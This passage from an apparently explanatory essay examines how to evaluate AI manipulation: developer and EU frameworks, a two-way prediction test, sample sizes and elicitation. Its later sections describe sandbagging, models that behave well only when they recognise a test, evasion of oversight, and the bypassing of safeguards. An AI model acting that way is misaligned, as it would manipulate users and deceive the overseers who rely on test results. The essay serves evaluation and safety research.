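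Zaman and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting which factors will matter in a new task. When manipulation means misrepresenting facts, as in sales, how hard it is to succeed honestly matters most. When it means misrepresenting or abusing what the model will do, as in bargaining, instructions and incentives matter more. They recorded three predictions for the inbox task before running it, and all were correct. This is encouraging, but with only six tasks, the overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant once they allowed for the grouping (p = 0.106).

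A model's willingness to help someone else persuade is a separate property. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme causes, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A company has to know about this behaviour too, but a refusal doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if it agreed.

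### What developers and regulators check

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a *critical capability level* for manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the level exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially". It also sets lower *alert thresholds* to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

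Gemini 3 Pro reached neither. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it influenced people more than non-AI material did, but not significantly more than earlier Gemini models. Comparing a model with the previous one can miss slow progress, because each improvement may be too small to detect. Comparing every new model with the same old one would help.

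In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework, which determines what safeguards a model needs before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework now covered only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual change in public opinion would probably not meet the last condition, however harmful it was.

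Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research.

Manipulation has since returned in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Anthropic has covered harmful manipulation in a compliance framework since December 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an assessment of it.

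European law is probably one reason for the return. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with binding rules. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Developers of the most advanced models who follow the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to the research centre CSET. Enforcement of the binding rules began on 2 August 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

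The Code's definition of manipulation comes closer to describing the modelling gap than either company's does. The *Safety & Security Chapter* mentions personalised targeting, influence over "high-stakes decision-makers" and cases where people can't reasonably detect the influence. It also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk. But it includes no measurement of how well people can predict a model, so a company could follow the Code without learning anything about that side of the gap.

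### Measuring both directions

A two-way test would need to give people and the model the same kind of task. For example, a few hundred people and a new model could each answer a set of two-option questions, such as which of two phone contracts a certain customer should choose. The model would then see ten of a person's answers and predict the rest, and people would predict the model's remaining answers after seeing ten of them.

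Raw accuracy would be misleading, because someone who always guesses the most common answer can score well without understanding anyone. A fairer measure, offered here only as an illustration, is how much of the remaining distance to perfect prediction each side covers:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}}$$

The base rate is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The modelling gap is the AI's skill at predicting people minus people's skill at predicting the AI. The table gives a worked example with invented results.

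| | Base rate | Accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predicting people | 60% | 80% | 0.50 |
| People predicting AI | 60% | 66% | 0.15 |
| Gap | | | 0.35 |

With 1,000 independent predictions on each side, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this gap would run from about 0.25 to 0.45. Predictions about the same person aren't fully independent, so a real test would need more predictions but would still be small by the standards of persuasion research.

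Some behaviour is hard to predict because it is inconsistent, even for someone who understands it well. If a model answers a question the same way only seven times out of ten, nobody can expect to predict its answer correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore ask both the people and the AI each question twice and report how consistent each was. They should also measure how well people predict other people. A skill score of 0.15 for predicting AI would be much less worrying if people scored only 0.20 at predicting each other than if they scored 0.50.

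Who makes the predictions also matters, because developers might score far better than users. A company that reported only its own staff's accuracy could make the gap look small even if its customers could do little better than guess.

A harder version of the test would ask each side to predict how different arguments would affect the other's choices, because a good score on ordinary choices wouldn't show that either side could change the other's behaviour. The model could first predict what each person would choose after hearing each of three arguments for the more expensive contract. Testers would then give each person one of the arguments at random. If the model could predict which argument would work on which person, it would have the kind of knowledge a manipulator needs. People could likewise try to predict how the model would respond to their different arguments.

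### Early signs

Until someone runs such a test regularly, narrower results could give some warning. Three would be particularly informative.

| Sign | Recent result | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Success in MindGames when the bot's views are hidden | 6% for o3, against 65% when it could see them | A large rise in the first figure |
| Extra persuasion from a personal profile | 0.4 points out of 100 | A rise to several points |
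| People's accuracy at predicting new models | One-off studies, mostly of older models | A fall with each release, on the same questions |

A rise in the first figure would mean models had learned to find out what a listener knows and wants, and to act on it. A larger benefit from profiles would mean facts about a person had become useful for persuading that person, which would strengthen the case for limiting access to personal data. Falling human accuracy would mean the gap was widening because people understood models less well, even if models had learned nothing new about people.

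Each sign could also give a false alarm. A company could raise its model's MindGames score with simple software, and the score is weak evidence about real customers, who volunteer information. People might become worse at predicting models only because the models changed twice in a month, in which case their accuracy should recover with practice. If all three signs moved together over several releases, these explanations would be much less convincing.

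The signs could also be absent when there is danger. For example, a model that became more persuasive by making more claims would not trigger any of them, so developers would still need to measure its overall influence.

### How many people does a test need?

The benefit of a profile is the most expensive sign to follow. By the same calculation as for comparing two chatbots, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

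$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference to detect. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded.) If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, the numbers are as follows.

| Difference to detect | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 800 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 20,000 |
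| 0.5 points | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The study that put the benefit of personal information at 0.4 points therefore needed almost 77,000 participants, and a study of a few hundred people that finds no benefit hasn't shown that there is none. At £3 for a 20-minute session, a test with 80,000 people would cost £240,000 in payments to participants alone. A leading developer could afford that, but most universities could not, and the test would soon be out of date.

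To tell whether the benefit has grown since the previous model, testers have to compare two differences, which requires four groups and twice as many people in each. Detecting growth of half a point would take 320,000 people, while 2 points would take 20,000, which is realistic for an occasional test. So this sign could reveal a large jump but probably not a gradual rise.

Testers can use fewer participants by adjusting for what they already know about each person. If opinions before and after a conversation have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier opinion removes 64 per cent of the variance and reduces the number needed per group to detect a 2-point difference from 2,500 to 900. Asking about several policies would also help, as long as people's answers on one didn't just repeat their answers on another.

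### Simulated users and ethical limits

Language models can play the part of users, and 80,000 simulated conversations cost far less than 80,000 real ones. Simulations are useful for measuring how often a model tries to manipulate and for finding problems to check with people later, but they can mislead even for these purposes. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations than with real participants, probably because the two kinds of conversation went differently.

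Simulated users are worse than real participants for measuring the modelling gap. If the simulation misrepresents people, a model that does well against it may only have learned the simulation's quirks. If the simulation is accurate, the model running it already predicts people well, so the gap has opened before the test begins. A sensible approach is to run simulated users through thousands of situations, then test the few most worrying ones with real participants.

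Tests on people are limited in a different way, because researchers may not seriously harm participants. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethical experiment can test whether a chatbot would talk someone out of their savings, so researchers have to use small bonuses and invented supplements. People may be less careful with a £1 bonus than with a pension, which would make laboratory results too alarming. But researchers tend to keep the most vulnerable people out of risky studies, which would make the results too reassuring.

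The best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is that real conversations involve the high stakes and vulnerable people that experiments lack. In July 2026, companies that had signed the EU's Code discussed with officials how information about real use could complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

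Monitoring has two serious weaknesses as an early warning, though. It starts after the public has the model, and a transcript doesn't show what the user would have believed or done otherwise. A gradual release could help with the second problem. If a company gave a new model to a random tenth of its users first, it could compare their later decisions with everyone else's. The company should ask for their consent and would have to measure something users care about, such as whether they regretted a purchase, rather than how long they kept chatting.

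### Getting a model to show what it can do

A test can also miss an ability because the testers didn't bring it out, a problem called *under-elicitation*. When researchers gave o1-preview a little more structure in MindGames, its success rate rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. A company that ran only the plain version would have badly underestimated what a customer could get from the same model with a few days of programming.

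Safeguards can hide an ability in the same way. If Gemini's safeguards made it dull on medical topics, the health studies measured the effect of the safeguards as well as Gemini's persuasive skill. Someone could bypass the safeguards or use a similar model without them, so developers should also test a version with as few safeguards as possible, under supervision.

Under the EU's Code, developers must make at least as much effort to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it would. For manipulation, this could mean giving the model a user's history, letting it practise, and adding software that picks the most persuasive of several replies. OpenAI treats a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how far the model's abilities might exceed that bound.

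### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation can also miss an ability because the model hides it. Deliberately underperforming is called *sandbagging*, and the Code requires developers to minimise the risk of it during tests. A model might also behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose it manipulates people in 10 per cent of real conversations, but recognises 80 per cent of test conversations and never manipulates anyone in those. Testers would then see manipulation in only 2 per cent of test conversations.

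Recognising a test depends partly on understanding people, because an AI system has to infer what the testers are looking for. The modelling gap could therefore weaken the tests meant to detect it.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness, a model's ability to find out and use facts about its own circumstances. It also solved 1 of 4 challenges on stealth, the ability to evade oversight. These scores are low, but newer models may do better. Google DeepMind's current framework calls for regular assessments once the company can no longer rule out that a model with these abilities would significantly undermine human control.

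Studies of manipulation rarely check whether models suspect they are being tested. Zaman and colleagues did not tell their models that anyone would score them, but acknowledge that they did not measure whether the models suspected it. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to manipulation.

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, with permission, and avoiding tidy scenarios and invented company names. They can also run an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of each scenario to see whether the model behaves better in the artificial one. Other checks are to look inside the model for signs that it has identified a test, or to train it briefly on the task and see whether its score jumps suspiciously. After release, an alarm that flags unfamiliar behaviour,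 like the one in the ultimatum game, could run even if testers didn't know the model's goal.

The two-way test could also help here. A model could lower its score for predicting people by guessing badly on purpose. It would have more trouble hiding a difference between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use if people predicted both. Suppose people who had studied a model's test transcripts predicted its replies well in new tests but much worse in real conversations of the same kind. The model might be treating the tests differently, and its good test results would be poor evidence of how it behaves with users.
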